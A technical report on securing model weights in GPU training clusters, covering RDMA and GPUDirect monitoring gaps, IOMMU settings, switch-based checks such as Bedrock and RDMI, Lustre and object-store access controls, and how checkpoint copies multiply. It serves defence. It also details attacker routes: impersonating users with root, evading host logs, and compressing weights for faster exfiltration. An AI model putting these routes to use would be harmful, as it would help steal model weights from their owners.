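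RDMA itself causes most of this blind spot, because the firewall also misses RDMA transfers from host memory. GPUDirect adds to it by removing the copy in host memory, where endpoint software could have inspected the data.

Another machine can also start the transfer, in which case the server's logs contain no outgoing transfer. Xing and colleagues describe a silent theft from a compromised server that works this way.

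### Saving from a GPU to storage

A program normally saves GPU data to a file by copying it into host memory and asking the kernel to write it. The kernel's file system then passes the data to a local drive or a storage server. Logging can record the file name and each write, and endpoint software can scan the contents.

GPUDirect Storage transfers data directly between GPU memory and storage, without passing it through a buffer in host memory, which NVIDIA's *Installation and Troubleshooting Guide* calls a bounce buffer. The program still opens the file through the kernel, which checks permissions, and then asks NVIDIA's library to make the transfer. The library usually passes the request to a driver through a general control call instead of the standard read and write calls, so a logging rule that covers only the standard calls would miss the transfer.

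| Tool on the server | Ordinary network transfer | GPUDirect RDMA | GPUDirect Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| System-call logging | Connection and every send | Registration and connection setup | File opening and, usually, a control call per transfer |
| Firewall and packet capture | Every packet | Setup traffic at most | Setup traffic at most, if the storage uses RDMA |
| Endpoint security software | The program, its connections and the data | The program and its setup calls | The program and the file it opens |

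According to NVIDIA, the library can keep a log file for each application and trace the calls it receives. These records help with troubleshooting, but they are weak evidence against an attacker because the library runs inside the program it records.

Some checkpoint saves still go through host memory on a server with GPUDirect Storage. A post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *How to verify GPUDirect Storage's P2P DMA is working correctly*, lists one server's settings. They leave direct writes off for two parallel file systems, WekaFS and IBM Spectrum Scale, so a checkpoint saved to either would go through host memory. An operator should therefore check the read and write settings separately.

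### Controls on registering memory

NVIDIA's driver normally lets a process pin only GPU memory that it owns. Under an older method, the driver gives access to any process that presents two tokens, one of which is a random 64-bit number. NVIDIA has discouraged this method since version 6.0 of CUDA, its GPU programming software, but still supports it. When the owning process frees the memory or exits, the driver cancels the mapping and access ends.

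Leaving the GPUDirect RDMA kernel module unloaded may not disable the feature on servers that don't need it. An administrator has to load the module after every restart, but according to NVIDIA's *GPU troubleshooting*, recent Linux kernels with NVIDIA's open-source driver provide the feature in a second way, which NCCL uses automatically. Even if the operator disabled both, a program could copy the weights into host memory and send them by ordinary RDMA.

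Recording the setup of queue pairs is more useful. An administrator can use eBPF, a Linux feature for running small programs in the kernel, to record which process created each queue pair and where it connected. An attacker with root could turn off this monitoring, so the server should send its records to another machine immediately.

### The IOMMU and PCIe access control

A faulty or malicious adapter could read or write memory that nobody registered. The IOMMU (input-output memory management unit) guards against this by translating the addresses that devices use and blocking requests for memory that the operating system has not mapped for them.

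Two devices below the same PCIe switch could avoid this check by communicating directly. PCIe access control services (ACS) can make the switch send their traffic up toward the processor, where the IOMMU can check it, but this longer route slows GPUDirect.

Linux turns the IOMMU on by default, according to AMD's *Input-Output Memory Management Unit (IOMMU)*. An administrator can disable it or put it in pass-through mode, in which devices use physical addresses without translation. Both major GPU makers have instructions for relaxing these controls.

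| Control | Vendor's instruction | Protection lost |
|---|---|---|
| IOMMU | NVIDIA requires it to be off or in pass-through mode for GPUDirect RDMA | A device can reach memory that the system did not assign to it |
| ACS, without virtual machines | NVIDIA tells operators to turn it off on PCIe switches | Devices can communicate without passing the IOMMU |
| ACS, with virtual machines | NVIDIA keeps it on and enables address translation services on the adapter | The IOMMU trusts addresses that the adapter marks as already translated |

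AMD's *Troubleshooting for common GPU cluster networking issues* similarly recommends checking that the IOMMU is in pass-through mode when one NCCL warning appears. NVIDIA warns that leaving ACS on can greatly reduce performance or make a program hang.

These settings make little difference to a local user, because the adapter still checks memory keys and the driver still checks who owns GPU memory. They matter when an attacker has altered the firmware of an adapter or drive, as Warren did with an InfiniBand adapter in 2012. The altered device could then read all of host memory and any GPU memory it can reach. The forum post describes a server with its IOMMU disabled and an H100 GPU whose PCIe window, at 128 gibibytes, is large enough to cover all of the GPU's memory.

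The IOMMU would not stop a training program from sending weights from memory it had registered properly, since the operating system would have mapped that memory for the adapter. It also offers little protection against a root user, who can change its mappings.

With address translation services (the third row of the table), the adapter fetches translations from the IOMMU in advance and can then send requests directly to the GPU. This preserves most of the speed, but a compromised adapter could mark a false address as already translated. NVIDIA's instructions for virtual machines suggest that GPUDirect can work while the IOMMU translates addresses, although its manual sets a stricter requirement. An operator who rents out whole servers should test this arrangement before turning off the IOMMU's protection, because a previous customer may have tampered with a device.

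### Counters, switches and separate processors

The adapter handles every packet, so it can count packets even when the kernel cannot. Its counters usually give total traffic per port, and some adapters can also count traffic per queue pair. But an attacker with root can interfere with the software that reads and reports these counts.

Switches keep their own counters, which someone with root access to a server cannot change. Many Ethernet switches can also record the source and destination of a sample of packets. If a switch sampled one packet in 10,000, the example model's 2 terabytes of weights would produce about 49,000 samples, assuming 4,096 bytes of data per packet. Sending the weights slowly would not reduce this number. A stolen encryption key fits in one packet, so sampling would almost certainly miss it.

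NVIDIA's BlueField is a data processing unit (DPU), a card that runs its own operating system. If the operator locks the server out of the card's controls, an attacker with root on the server cannot turn off monitoring that runs on the card. *Remote Direct Memory Introspection* (Liu, Xing et al., 2023) describes a wider move by cloud providers to put security functions on such devices, including Amazon's Nitro and AMD's Pensando.

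A DPU monitors only the traffic that passes through it. In the Rubin design, a DPU handles storage and in-band management traffic, but the GPUs' own network ports would need separate monitoring. Inspecting all the data is difficult at these network speeds. Heer and colleagues point out that limited access to cache and memory restricts the programs BlueField-3 can run on passing traffic.

The BALBOA network card uses a reprogrammable chip that can capture all traffic at 100 Gb/s without slowing it. To reduce storage, the card can save only the headers. This is the realistic choice for a large cluster, because the 8,192 ports in the example could together send about 410 terabytes every second.

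BALBOA can also inspect the contents of incoming packets. Heer and colleagues trained a small neural network to distinguish malicious programs from common file types such as images and text. The network detected 97.83% of packets that consisted entirely of malicious code and 89.35% of cases where the code was part of a larger message. The inspection did not reduce throughput or add delay.

This does not show that a card could recognize weights, because weights resemble normal training traffic much more closely than a malicious program resembles an image. False alarms would also be a problem. A 400 Gb/s port can carry about 12 million full-size packets a second, so a detector that wrongly flagged one packet in a million would raise about 12 false alarms a second on every busy port.

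### Bedrock

Bedrock, a system from Xing and colleagues, puts RDMA security checks in a programmable switch, which can run its operator's code to read and change packets as they pass through. It works with RoCE, and it checks the sender, controls access to memory, and records requests.

The switch checks the sender by storing which port each network address belongs to and dropping packets that arrive from that address on any other port. This stops an attacker on another server from using the victim's address. The check cannot distinguish between two users of the same server, because their packets arrive at the same port and do not contain the sender's queue pair number.

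Bedrock solves this with an eBPF program on each server that makes every queue pair put its own number in the destination field. The switch then looks up the destination that this queue pair may contact and writes that destination's number into the packet. The switch could not recalculate the RDMA checksum after this change, so the researchers turned that checksum off and relied on Ethernet's.

For access control, the switch compares the requested operation and address range with a list of rules. At the largest number of rules the test switch could hold, the list took up 68.75% of the switch's specialized memory for matching address ranges.

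For the audit trail, Bedrock copies the details of each request, but not the data, to a logging server. Each log packet holds the details of eight requests, and in the tests the server used less than 90% of one processor core to receive the log. The switches in a full-size cluster would generate far more log packets, about 51 million a second if every port in the example sent requests for 1 megabyte at full speed. Logging only requests that cross from one job to another would greatly reduce that number.

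The researchers tested Bedrock against nine attack scenarios on a switch with 100 Gb/s ports and servers with 25 Gb/s adapters. It blocked forged requests, violations of the access rules and 1,000 malformed packets. Without Bedrock, an attacker used up more than 20,000 queue pairs in 80 seconds. Bedrock prevented this by limiting each user to 1,000 queue pairs, which would still allow the 192 connections per adapter in the training job described earlier. It also detected the Pythia attack from the pattern of reads in its log and cut off the attacker.

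The evidence is weaker for data theft. Bedrock recorded the reads that an investigator would need, but the evaluation for this scenario covered only the logging rate and server load. It did not test whether anyone could distinguish the theft from legitimate reads.

Bedrock had little effect on speed. Setting up a connection took 7.11 milliseconds instead of 7.04. In a standard database benchmark, requests took 3.2% longer on average and throughput fell by 1.0%. Running the same checks on a programmable network card was less predictable and reduced throughput by up to 53%. The card also cost $13.8 per Gb/s, compared with $2.7 for the switch.

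Bedrock depends on a trustworthy switch and readable packet headers. If network cards encrypted the RDMA headers, the switch could no longer check memory addresses or queue pair numbers. Suitable switches may also be difficult to buy, because in 2023 Intel stopped investing in new generations of Tofino, the chip used in the tests.

### Checking a server's kernel from outside

Bedrock monitors the network, but an operator also needs to know whether a server's monitoring software is still reliable. An attacker with root access can install a rootkit, which changes the kernel to hide programs, files or connections from that software. Remote Direct Memory Introspection (RDMI) uses RDMA to check for these changes from a programmable switch.

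When the server starts in a known good state, the operator creates RDMA connections that let the switch read the server's physical memory. The switch then follows the kernel's data structures from one address to the next. It can list the running processes or check that a system call still leads to legitimate kernel code. Like other one-sided reads, these checks do not involve the server's processor.

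Liu and colleagues wrote 11 checks, each 3 to 11 lines of code. Together, the checks detected all six rootkits in the tests. Four were existing programs, and the researchers built the other two from known techniques. The fastest check took 15.5 microseconds and the slowest about 150 milliseconds.

Monitoring speed matters because an attacker can make a change and quickly reverse it. In one test, a rootkit repeatedly changed a process's privileges and then restored them. RDMI caught every change at 200 a second. LibVMI, which inspects virtual machines from the hypervisor, caught only about 20% once the rate passed 50 a second.

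RDMI reduced throughput in database and web server tests by 0.1% to 5.6%, compared with 20% to 60% for LibVMI. When RDMI ran checks at the rate LibVMI could achieve with 32 virtual machines, it used 0.3 to 1.91 Gb/s of network bandwidth. The researchers estimated the extra cost of a suitable switch and one RDMA adapter at $794.

A rootkit could try to disconnect RDMI or send it false replies. The switch detected both in tests, because its requests went unanswered or it received two replies with the same sequence number. Other evasions are harder to detect because RDMI cannot read the processor's registers and may miss recent changes still in the processor's cache. The tests also ran with the IOMMU disabled. If it were on, an attacker with root access could create false mappings so that RDMI read the wrong memory, although address translation services might prevent this.

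In a training cluster, RDMI would also make the switch a valuable target. Someone who took it over could use its connections to read each server's host memory, including any weights held there during a checkpoint save. An operator would have to weigh better rootkit detection against this risk. RDMI checks the kernel, not outgoing traffic, so it would not detect theft by a program that left the kernel unchanged.

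### What traffic records can establish

Traffic records can show which server sent data, where it went, when, and how much. Inside a training cluster, the amount alone means little, since a legitimate job may send 2 terabytes through one port in 40 seconds. The destination is more informative. The job scheduler has a list of the servers assigned to each job, so an operator can compare it with the switches' records and investigate traffic between servers that should not be communicating.

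The records cannot show whether the data was weights. Legitimate traffic may include weights, and gradients and partial results are also long lists of numbers. An attacker could also encrypt the weights before sending them, which would defeat a tool that looks for their numerical patterns.

If the training software records what it keeps in each memory region, an investigator can use a log of memory addresses, such as Bedrock's, to tell that a read covered a region assigned to weights. This would be strong evidence against a careless attacker, but a more careful one with control of the training program could copy the weights to another region first.

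An attacker who copies weights to another server through RDMA still has to move them out of the cluster, usually over a slower network that carries much less legitimate traffic. An operator can cap the outgoing volume on that network, using equipment that the training servers do not control. With a cap of 100 gigabytes a day, moving the example model's weights out would take 20 days. Shrinking each parameter from two bytes to four bits would cut that to five days, but the copy would be less accurate.

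## Who may read a parallel file system or object store

If the storage system accepts an attacker's server as a client, the attacker can open a checkpoint file and copy it without forging packets or measuring delays. The copying will look like an ordinary read in the traffic records. Many parallel file systems decide whether to allow a read based on a user ID that the client machine supplies. Object stores usually require a signature made with a secret key.

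### How a parallel file system authorizes a read

A parallel file system keeps information about a file separate from its contents. Metadata servers hold the file's name, owner, permissions and a layout that lists the data servers storing its pieces. Each compute server runs client software that makes all these machines look like one local directory.

Lustre, an open-source system common on supercomputers, handles a read in four steps:

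1. A program asks to open a file, and the client sends the metadata server the program's user and group numbers.
2. The metadata server compares those numbers with the file's owner, group and permissions.
3. If they allow the read, the metadata server returns the layout.
4. The client requests the pieces from the data servers, often from many at once.

The second step relies on ID numbers that the client machine supplies. NFS, an older network file-sharing protocol, has the same weakness in its basic mode. Red Hat's *The AUTH_SYS authentication method* explains that the client sends the user's ID numbers to the server, and Oracle's *NFS Authentication and Encryption Options* (2017) warns that anyone with root access on a client can easily defeat this check.

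In the fourth step, the data servers need a way to know that the metadata server approved the read. An early Lustre design document, *Capability dld*, describes a signed proof of permission, called a capability, which the metadata server would give to the client and the data server would verify before each read. The security chapters of the current manual instead describe controls based on identifying the client machine.

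Ceph, another open-source storage system, divides the work differently. According to Ceph's documentation, the metadata server in its file system, CephFS, can give a client a file's owner, group and permissions, and the client can then check some permissions itself. The data servers separately check whether the client's key covers the pool that holds the data. An old report, Ceph's *Bug #17937*, shows why both checks matter. A client whose key did not cover a pool could not read a file stored there, but its request to delete the file produced no error.

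### What Lustre accepts by default

Lustre does not authenticate clients unless an administrator turns authentication on. Without authentication, any machine on the network that knows the names of the management server and the file system can mount the file system, according to *Lustre Kerberos Update* (Buisson, 2023). The machine can also join as a storage server, and Lustre might then place pieces of new checkpoints on it.

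An attacker with root on one client can also act as other users. Suppose only the training account may open the example cluster's checkpoint directory, and the attacker has root on a development server that mounts the same file system. Root can run a program under any user number, so the attacker uses the training account's. The metadata server finds that this number matches the directory's owner and returns the layout. Its checks work as designed, but they don't verify that the request came from the training account.

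A local user cannot do this, because the client's kernel sends their actual user ID. The default is therefore reasonable while the operator controls root on every client, but not when customers rent whole machines or an intruder gains root on a client.

Root squash, a common but limited remedy, replaces root's user number with that of a low-privilege account, usually called "nobody". This protects files that belong to root, but Lustre's operations manual warns that it does not stop users from accessing other users' files. The attacker in the example was already using the training account's number, so root squash would make no difference.

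AWS and Google Cloud both leave root squash off by default on new managed Lustre file systems, according to AWS's *Lustre root squash* and Google Cloud's *IP-based access control*. Google describes its checks as best effort rather than a security guarantee, and tells customers to rely mainly on firewall rules that admit only trusted machines. It also advises them to disable IP forwarding, because a client could otherwise impersonate an address exempt from root squash.

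Root squash can also break ordinary jobs. Thomas (2025), an administrator writing on a Lustre mailing list, suspected this when jobs failed under Slurm, a widely used job scheduler. Slurm's job program ran as root, so Lustre treated it as "nobody", and it could not enter output directories that were closed to other users. An administrator might respond by opening the directories to everyone or exempting the compute servers from root squash, but either change weakens the protection.

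### Nodemaps

Lustre's nodemaps are more useful against someone with root on a client host. A nodemap is a policy for a group of clients, which Lustre normally identifies by network address. It can translate the clients' user IDs, restrict the clients to one directory, and reject users it has no mapping for.

Translation limits which users an attacker can impersonate. The Lustre Collective's *Practical Multi-Tenancy for HPC/Cloud in 2026* (2026) gives an example in which each tenant has its own range of 100,000 numbers. The first tenant's range starts at 100,000, so its user 530 becomes 100,530 on the servers, and its root user becomes 100,000. An attacker with root on one of that tenant's clients can still impersonate any of the tenant's users, but not users outside the tenant's range.

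The directory restriction, called a fileset, adds a second barrier. A client in the nodemap can mount only its own part of the file system. Lustre 2.17 allows several filesets per nodemap, so an operator could give a client access to its training data and its own checkpoints and nothing else.

Two nodemap settings can undo most of this. "Trusted" makes the servers accept the client's user IDs without translation, and "admin" lets the client's root user keep root privileges on the file system. *Lustre Nodemap Update* (Vef, 2025) reserves the combination for servers and administrative clients. Machines that match no other nodemap fall into a default one. An administrator who sees permission errors after turning nodemaps on may set both options there to clear them, which gives every unknown machine full access. The Lustre Collective's example instead prevents these machines from mounting the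 file system.

The manual also describes a check on SELinux, a Linux feature that can stop a user from reading files above their security level. A nodemap can require each client to report that it is running the correct SELinux policy. This helps against local users and misconfigured machines, but is weaker against someone with root access to the host, who controls the software that sends the report.

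The main weakness of an ordinary nodemap is that it depends on network addresses. An attacker who takes over another tenant's address also gets that tenant's nodemap. Someone with root on a host can do this on RoCE, and briefly on InfiniBand. The Lustre Collective therefore places each tenant on its own VLAN, which works if the switches assign the VLAN.

### Shared keys and Kerberos

Lustre can also require each machine to have a shared-secret key. The administrator copies a key file to the servers and to each permitted client, and a machine without the file cannot mount the file system. Lustre Wiki's *Shared Secret Key Authentication And Encryption* explains that the servers accept a key only from the addresses in the key's nodemap, so an attacker would need both the matching key and a permitted address.

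*Changing nodemap membership paradigms* (Buisson, 2025) presents an option for Lustre to identify a client by its key alone. Operators would no longer have to update address lists when a tenant moves between machines, and one machine could hold mounts for several tenants. However, a stolen key would work from any machine that could reach the servers, unless the operator had banned that machine's address. The Lustre Collective lists the option among the improvements for version 2.18 and later.

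Removing a key from the servers stops new connections, but the manual says Lustre has no way to clear existing sessions, which last a week by default. An attacker who is already connected could copy the example model's weights many times in that week. The manual suggests that one hour could be a reasonable session limit, and an operator can also end every session at once by taking the storage offline.

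A more basic limit of shared keys is that they authenticate machines, not users. An attacker with root on a permitted client already has its key and can use any user ID the nodemap allows.

Kerberos, a login system in which a central server issues temporary credentials called tickets, can authenticate both. A user then needs a valid ticket as well as the right user number. Root on a machine can steal the tickets of users who have worked there, but cannot create tickets for users who have not. The training account would probably have a ticket on every training server, so Kerberos protects its checkpoints mainly from other machines.

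| Lustre setting | What a machine needs to connect | Users whom host root can impersonate |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Network access and the system's names | Any user, including root |
| Root squash | The same | Any user except root |
| Nodemap with translated numbers | An address in the nodemap | Any user in the tenant's range |
| The same with shared keys | The address and the key | Any user in the tenant's range |
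| Kerberos | A machine credential | Users with tickets on that machine |

Kerberos authentication slows storage only slightly. Buisson reports no effect on bandwidth and a slowdown of 5–10% in metadata operations such as opening files. The administrative burden is greater, because the operator needs a Kerberos server and a run that lasts for weeks has to renew its tickets or lose access to storage partway through.

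Buisson also says that the earlier Kerberos code barely compiled and crashed when enabled, because so few people used it. Lustre's developers have since repaired the code and now test it regularly. Version 2.16 includes the improvements.

Both methods can also encrypt traffic, but encryption slows transfers much more. In a 2018 test with one data server, a Lustre user named Mark found that encryption with shared keys cut read speed by 81% and write speed by 53%. He used virtual machines that encrypted the data in software, so his results are weak evidence of how current hardware would perform.

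### How other systems compare

IBM Storage Scale, formerly called GPFS, lets one cluster mount another's file system. According to IBM's *Remote user access to a GPFS file system*, the owner of the data turns on and enforces root squash, while the remote administrator controls the translation of user IDs. IBM describes only root squash as a security feature and the translation as a convenience. As in Lustre, root squash does not stop remote root from acting as an ordinary user.

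The parallel file system BeeGFS authenticates connections with a single secret file that the administrator copies to every machine. In May 2022, the head of engineering at ThinkParQ, which develops BeeGFS, announced that authentication would become the default, in response to a Twitter discussion about systems running without the file (Falk, 2022). According to the current documentation, BeeGFS services will not start without the secret unless the administrator explicitly disables authentication. The secret blocks machines that don't have it, but root on any client can read it, and it cannot separate tenants because they all share it.

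Ceph can give each client a separate key with its own permissions. SUSE's security guidance for Ceph recommends this and warns against reusing a key between clients with different security needs. A stolen key then exposes only the directories and pools it covers.

DAOS, an object-based storage system that Intel originally developed, runs a small agent on each client machine. The agent uses the operating system to identify the user who started a program, then signs that identity, and DAOS checks it against each dataset's access list. Anyone with root access on the client can start a program as another user, so the signature is better evidence of which machine a request came from than of which user made it.

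As with remote flash drives, moving the client to a BlueField card could keep its credentials away from root on the server. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* runs the DAOS client on a BlueField-3, where RDMA transfers were about as fast as on the host. The researchers tested the prototype's speed but not this protection.

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek built 3FS for its own training clusters. The same paper reports that a 3FS installation with 180 storage servers read data at a combined 6.6 tebibytes per second, enough to deliver the example model's weights in about 0.3 seconds if many clients shared the work. According to Lockwood's notes, 3FS keeps its metadata in a distributed key-value store, a simple kind of database. DeepSeek's design notes cover file ownership and permissions but not tenants or encryption, so 3FS is best suited to a single trusted team.

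| System | Client authentication | Per-user authorization | Tenant separation | Encryption option | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lustre | Shared keys or Kerberos | File permissions and access lists; Kerberos can verify the user | Nodemaps and filesets | Network traffic; file contents on the client | No client authentication |
| IBM Storage Scale | Keys between machines and clusters | File permissions and access lists | Separate clusters, with optional root squash | Network traffic and stored files | Machines authenticate; root squash off |
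| BeeGFS | One secret for all machines | File permissions; access lists in recent versions | None from the shared secret | Administrative traffic | Secret required |
| Ceph | Separate key for each client | File permissions, with some checks on the client | Keys limited to directories or pools | Network traffic and disks | Keys required; network encryption off |
| DAOS | Certificate for each machine's agent | Access lists on datasets | Separate pools and datasets | Control messages | Certificates required |
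| 3FS | Token file on the client | File ownership and permissions | Not in the design notes | Not in the design notes | Not in the design notes |

In most of these systems, strong authentication verifies the connected machine, which then identifies the user making the request. Of the arrangements compared here, only Lustre with Kerberos requires the user to authenticate separately. None of these checks stops the false commands to remote flash drives described earlier.

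### Flaws in the checks

Software errors can give a local user some of the access that normally requires root. *CVE-2023-51786*, which daniel (2024) posted to a security mailing list, describes a Lustre flaw that let users read files that the file permissions should have kept from them. The attacker needed an account on a client, and not every installation was affected. The flaw did not let users reach files outside the directory their nodemap allowed, so a fileset would have limited the damage even before the operator installed the fix.

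CVE-2025-52555, a Ceph flaw disclosed in June 2025, had a similar result. An ordinary user could change the permissions on a directory that belonged to root and then read or alter its contents. The attack worked only where CephFS was mounted through ceph-fuse, a client that runs outside the kernel. Ceph fixed the flaw in versions 17.2.8, 18.2.5 and 19.2.3. If a cluster's checkpoints belong to root, as they may when jobs run as root, a flaw of this kind exposes them to anyone with an account.

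### Object stores

An object store keeps each file, or object, in a container called a bucket and serves it over a web interface. The client signs each request with a secret key. The store verifies the signature, identifies the account or role the key belongs to, and checks what that account or role may do. A client cannot become another user by changing a user ID number, and an attacker with root on a server gets only the permissions of the keys on that server.

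Two kinds of policy set permissions in an object store. An identity policy belongs to a user or role and lists what it may do, such as reading objects in a particular bucket. A bucket policy belongs to the bucket and lists who may use it. In Amazon's S3, either one can allow a request from within the same account, but a request from another account normally needs permission from both. A rule that explicitly denies a request overrides any permission. An operator could therefore write a bucket policy that denies any request for checkpoints made from outside the cluster's network, and it would still apply if someone later gave a user too many permissions.

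A signed link lets someone use the store without an account. The owner of a key signs a web address that states what the link allows and when it expires. Anyone who has the link can use it until then, because the store checks the signature, not the user's identity. The links are convenient for sharing a model with a partner, but they can easily end up in emails, logs and source code.

In 2023, the cloud security company Wiz found a link in a public code repository where Microsoft's AI researchers shared image recognition models. The link contained an Azure storage token that gave access to the entire storage account instead of just the models. The account held 38 terabytes of private data, equivalent to 19 copies of the example model's weights. The data included backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages.

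The token also allowed visitors to change and delete files, so an attacker could have planted malicious code in the models that other people downloaded. It was due to expire in 2051. Microsoft cancelled it two days after Wiz reported it, and said that no customer data was exposed.

No access check failed in this case, because the token was valid. Tokens of this type are also hard to track, because anyone with the account's key can create one on their own computer and Azure has no list of them. To cancel one, the owner has to replace the account's key. Azure also offers tokens tied to a user's login, which last no more than seven days.

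Stolen keys cause similar problems. In January 2025, the security company Halcyon described a group it called Codefinger that used stolen AWS keys to encrypt victims' S3 files and demanded payment. The keys let the attackers read and write the files without exploiting a flaw in S3, and a training job's key commonly gives the same access to its checkpoints. An operator can reduce the risk by keeping older versions of each object and denying the job permission to delete those versions.

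Stores that run inside a cluster may need more setup than a public cloud service. In NVIDIA's AIStore, an object store for AI data, the administrator has to enable token authentication. The login service automatically creates an account with full rights, so the administrator should protect its password and give training jobs more limited accounts.

### Why training jobs receive broad access

A training job often has more access than it uses, partly because any server may need a slice that another server saved. If the example job restarts after a failure, the scheduler may place it on different servers or split the model differently. This makes it difficult to restrict each server to its own slices, so operators commonly run the whole job under a shared service account. If several projects use the same account, a compromise of one job exposes the checkpoints of all of them.

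Containers can widen access further. Many container images run their programs as root, and unless the container system translates user IDs, the file system receives root's ID. If an administrator then turns on root squash, jobs may no longer be able to save their checkpoints.

Mounting the whole file system is also convenient, because a job can use any dataset without a new request to the administrator. Commonly, each server mounts everything, and Kubernetes, which manages the containers, gives each container access only to its own directory. The Lustre Collective points out that the separation then depends entirely on the security of Kubernetes and the containers. A program that escapes from its container and gains root on the server can reach every directory mounted on it.

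The first step in narrowing access is to give each project its own account. Each job can then have read-only access to its training data, write access to its own checkpoint directory, and no access to other projects' models. The operator can put development servers in a nodemap that excludes the checkpoint directory, which would stop the attack at the start of this section's Lustre example. Containers can run as ordinary users, or the system can map their root user to an unprivileged user ID.

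These changes require ongoing work to create accounts, keep the mappings correct and fix jobs that fail because a permission is missing. The training job can still read its own model, so malicious code inside that job still has access to the weights. The main benefit is that theft would have to start from that job, on far fewer machines and under an account that has few other uses and that the operator can monitor closely.

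### NIST's guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published two guides for this kind of system. One of them, *High-Performance Computing Security* (SP 800-223; Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), provides a common reference design that divides a system into four zones, for user access, management, computing and data storage. The storage zone includes parallel file systems such as Lustre and GPFS, according to HPCwire's (2023) report on a draft.

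The zones help an operator find paths that should not exist, such as one from a user's login server to the storage system's management software. They do not determine who may read a file, because compute servers need a path to storage and an attacker with root on one of them can use that path.

HPCwire also describes how MIT stopped its administrators from logging in directly as root. They instead use a tool that grants root privileges for individual commands and records who ran them. This makes misuse easier to trace, provided the records go to another machine. Lustre can also log file access from the clients in a nodemap, but the administrator has to turn on its change log.

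The second guide, SP 800-234, became final on 4 May 2026, according to NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security Working Group*. In it, Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) adapt 60 of NIST's general security controls to high-performance computing. They name training AI models as one use of high-performance computing and protecting those models as one reason to secure it.

The guide starts from NIST's moderate baseline, a standard set of controls for systems where a breach would cause serious harm. NIST has a stricter baseline for systems where the harm would be severe or catastrophic. The guide allows operators to add controls for their own needs, and a laboratory that stores the weights of a leading model should consider whether its checkpoint storage needs the stricter baseline.

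## What a checkpoint contains and how its copies multiply

A large training run saves thousands of checkpoints, and other teams and systems copy some of them for backup, testing and further training. The permissions on the original directory don't protect copies stored elsewhere. An attacker needs only one complete copy of the weights and can take it from wherever the protection is weakest.

### What is in a checkpoint

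The example model's weights occupy 2 TB, but its full checkpoint occupies 14 TB. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the breakdown for mixed-precision training, the usual method. The GPUs calculate with two-byte weights to save time and memory. Each training step changes a weight so slightly that rounding to two bytes could erase the change, so the optimizer also keeps a four-byte master copy of every weight. Adam, a common optimizer, adds two running averages for each parameter, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square.

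| Part | Bytes per parameter | Size in the example | Use to a thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working weights | 2 | 2 TB | Running the model |
| Master copy of the weights | 4 | 4 TB | Running the model, after rounding |
| Average of the gradients | 4 | 4 TB | Continuing the training |
| Average of the squared gradients | 4 | 4 TB | Continuing the training |
| Whole checkpoint | 14 | 14 TB | All of these |

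The checkpoint contains the weights twice, once in the weight files and once as a master copy in the optimizer's files. If an operator closely guards only the weight files, a thief can take the master copy and round it to recover the weights.

At 50 GB/s, one port could send the whole checkpoint in 280 seconds, but a thief who only wants to run the model needs just 2 TB of it. Many models still work well at four bits per parameter, which cuts this to 0.5 TB and the transfer to ten seconds. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) advises developers to assume four-bit weights when they set limits on outgoing data. It also recommends a wide safety margin, because part of a model may be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) finds that a thief willing to retrain the model afterwards can compress it much further.

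The optimizer's averages help anyone who wants to resume the run exactly where it stopped. They determine how far each parameter moves in the next step, and without them the first steps may be unstable. But a thief with a similar cluster could rebuild them in less than three hours at ten seconds a step, because with common settings they mostly reflect the last 20 to 1,000 steps. Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model with a smaller amount of training, usually starts without them.

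A full checkpoint may also include the learning rate and the run's position in the training data. A thief does not need these details to run the model, but a competitor could use them to learn something about how the developer trains its models.

### Copies that protect against failures

Operators save often because large runs fail often. Han and colleagues cite a 54-day period of Meta's Llama 3 training in which the job stopped 466 times, 419 of them unexpectedly, or about one unexpected stop every three hours. If the example run failed at the same rate and saved every 30 minutes, it would lose an average of 15 minutes of work per failure, or nearly two hours a day.

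More frequent saves would reduce this loss, but writing 14 TB to remote storage every few minutes takes a lot of bandwidth. TierCheck therefore uses three tiers. Each server keeps recent checkpoint data in its own memory, for restarts after a software crash. It sends a second copy to the memory of a neighbouring server in the same rack, in case the first server fails. Full checkpoints go to remote storage less often and are used for recovery in the rare case that a whole rack is lost. Between full checkpoints, the system saves compressed records of what has changed.

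TierCheck completed a checkpoint in under 10 seconds in tests on 16 GPUs with models of up to 40 billion parameters. It reduced checkpointing overhead by 62.8% to 82.7% compared with earlier systems. The example model has 25 times as many parameters as the largest model tested, so these times may not apply to it.

Each server also holds a copy of its neighbour's part of the checkpoint, which makes theft from server memory somewhat easier. If the example cluster divided its checkpoint evenly among its 1,024 servers, each part would be about 14 GB. An attacker with root on one server could read both its part and the neighbour's, and so would need to take over only about half the servers to collect the whole checkpoint. This is still far harder than reading the parallel file system, where all the parts are in one directory.

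Copies in memory are also short-lived. TierCheck removes them to free memory for training once a full checkpoint has safely reached remote storage, but freeing memory does not by itself erase the contents. Parts cached on a server's flash drive can last longer because they survive a restart.

### Copies that leave the training run

Once a checkpoint looks promising, people outside the training run need it too.

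| Copy | Contents in the example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Server memory or flash drive | Parts of the 14 TB | Fast restart |
| Parallel file system | 14 TB per save | Restart after a larger failure |
| Object store | 14 TB, or 2 TB without the optimizer's state | Long-term storage and sharing between sites |
| Backup | The same as the source | Recovery from deletion or ransomware |
| Evaluation | 2 TB | Testing the model's abilities and safety |
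| Fine-tuning | 2 TB to start, then up to 14 TB per new save | Adapting the model |
| Reinforcement-learning workers | 2 TB per complete set, or 1 TB at eight bits | Producing text for further training |
| Compressed version | 0.5 to 1 TB | Cheaper operation |

The smaller copies are more attractive to a thief. An evaluation copy contains everything needed to run the model and omits the 12 TB that a thief would discard. A compressed version is even smaller, and the developer has already checked that it works.

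Some developers use one system for several of these purposes. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an inference system that serves automated tests, staff, paying customers and reinforcement learning, and can start a new deployment in seconds. One system is easier to secure than four, but a flaw in it could expose models still in training as well as released ones.

### Reinforcement learning

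In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and the trainer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Separate GPUs, called rollout workers, usually produce the attempts, so they continually receive new weights as training progresses.

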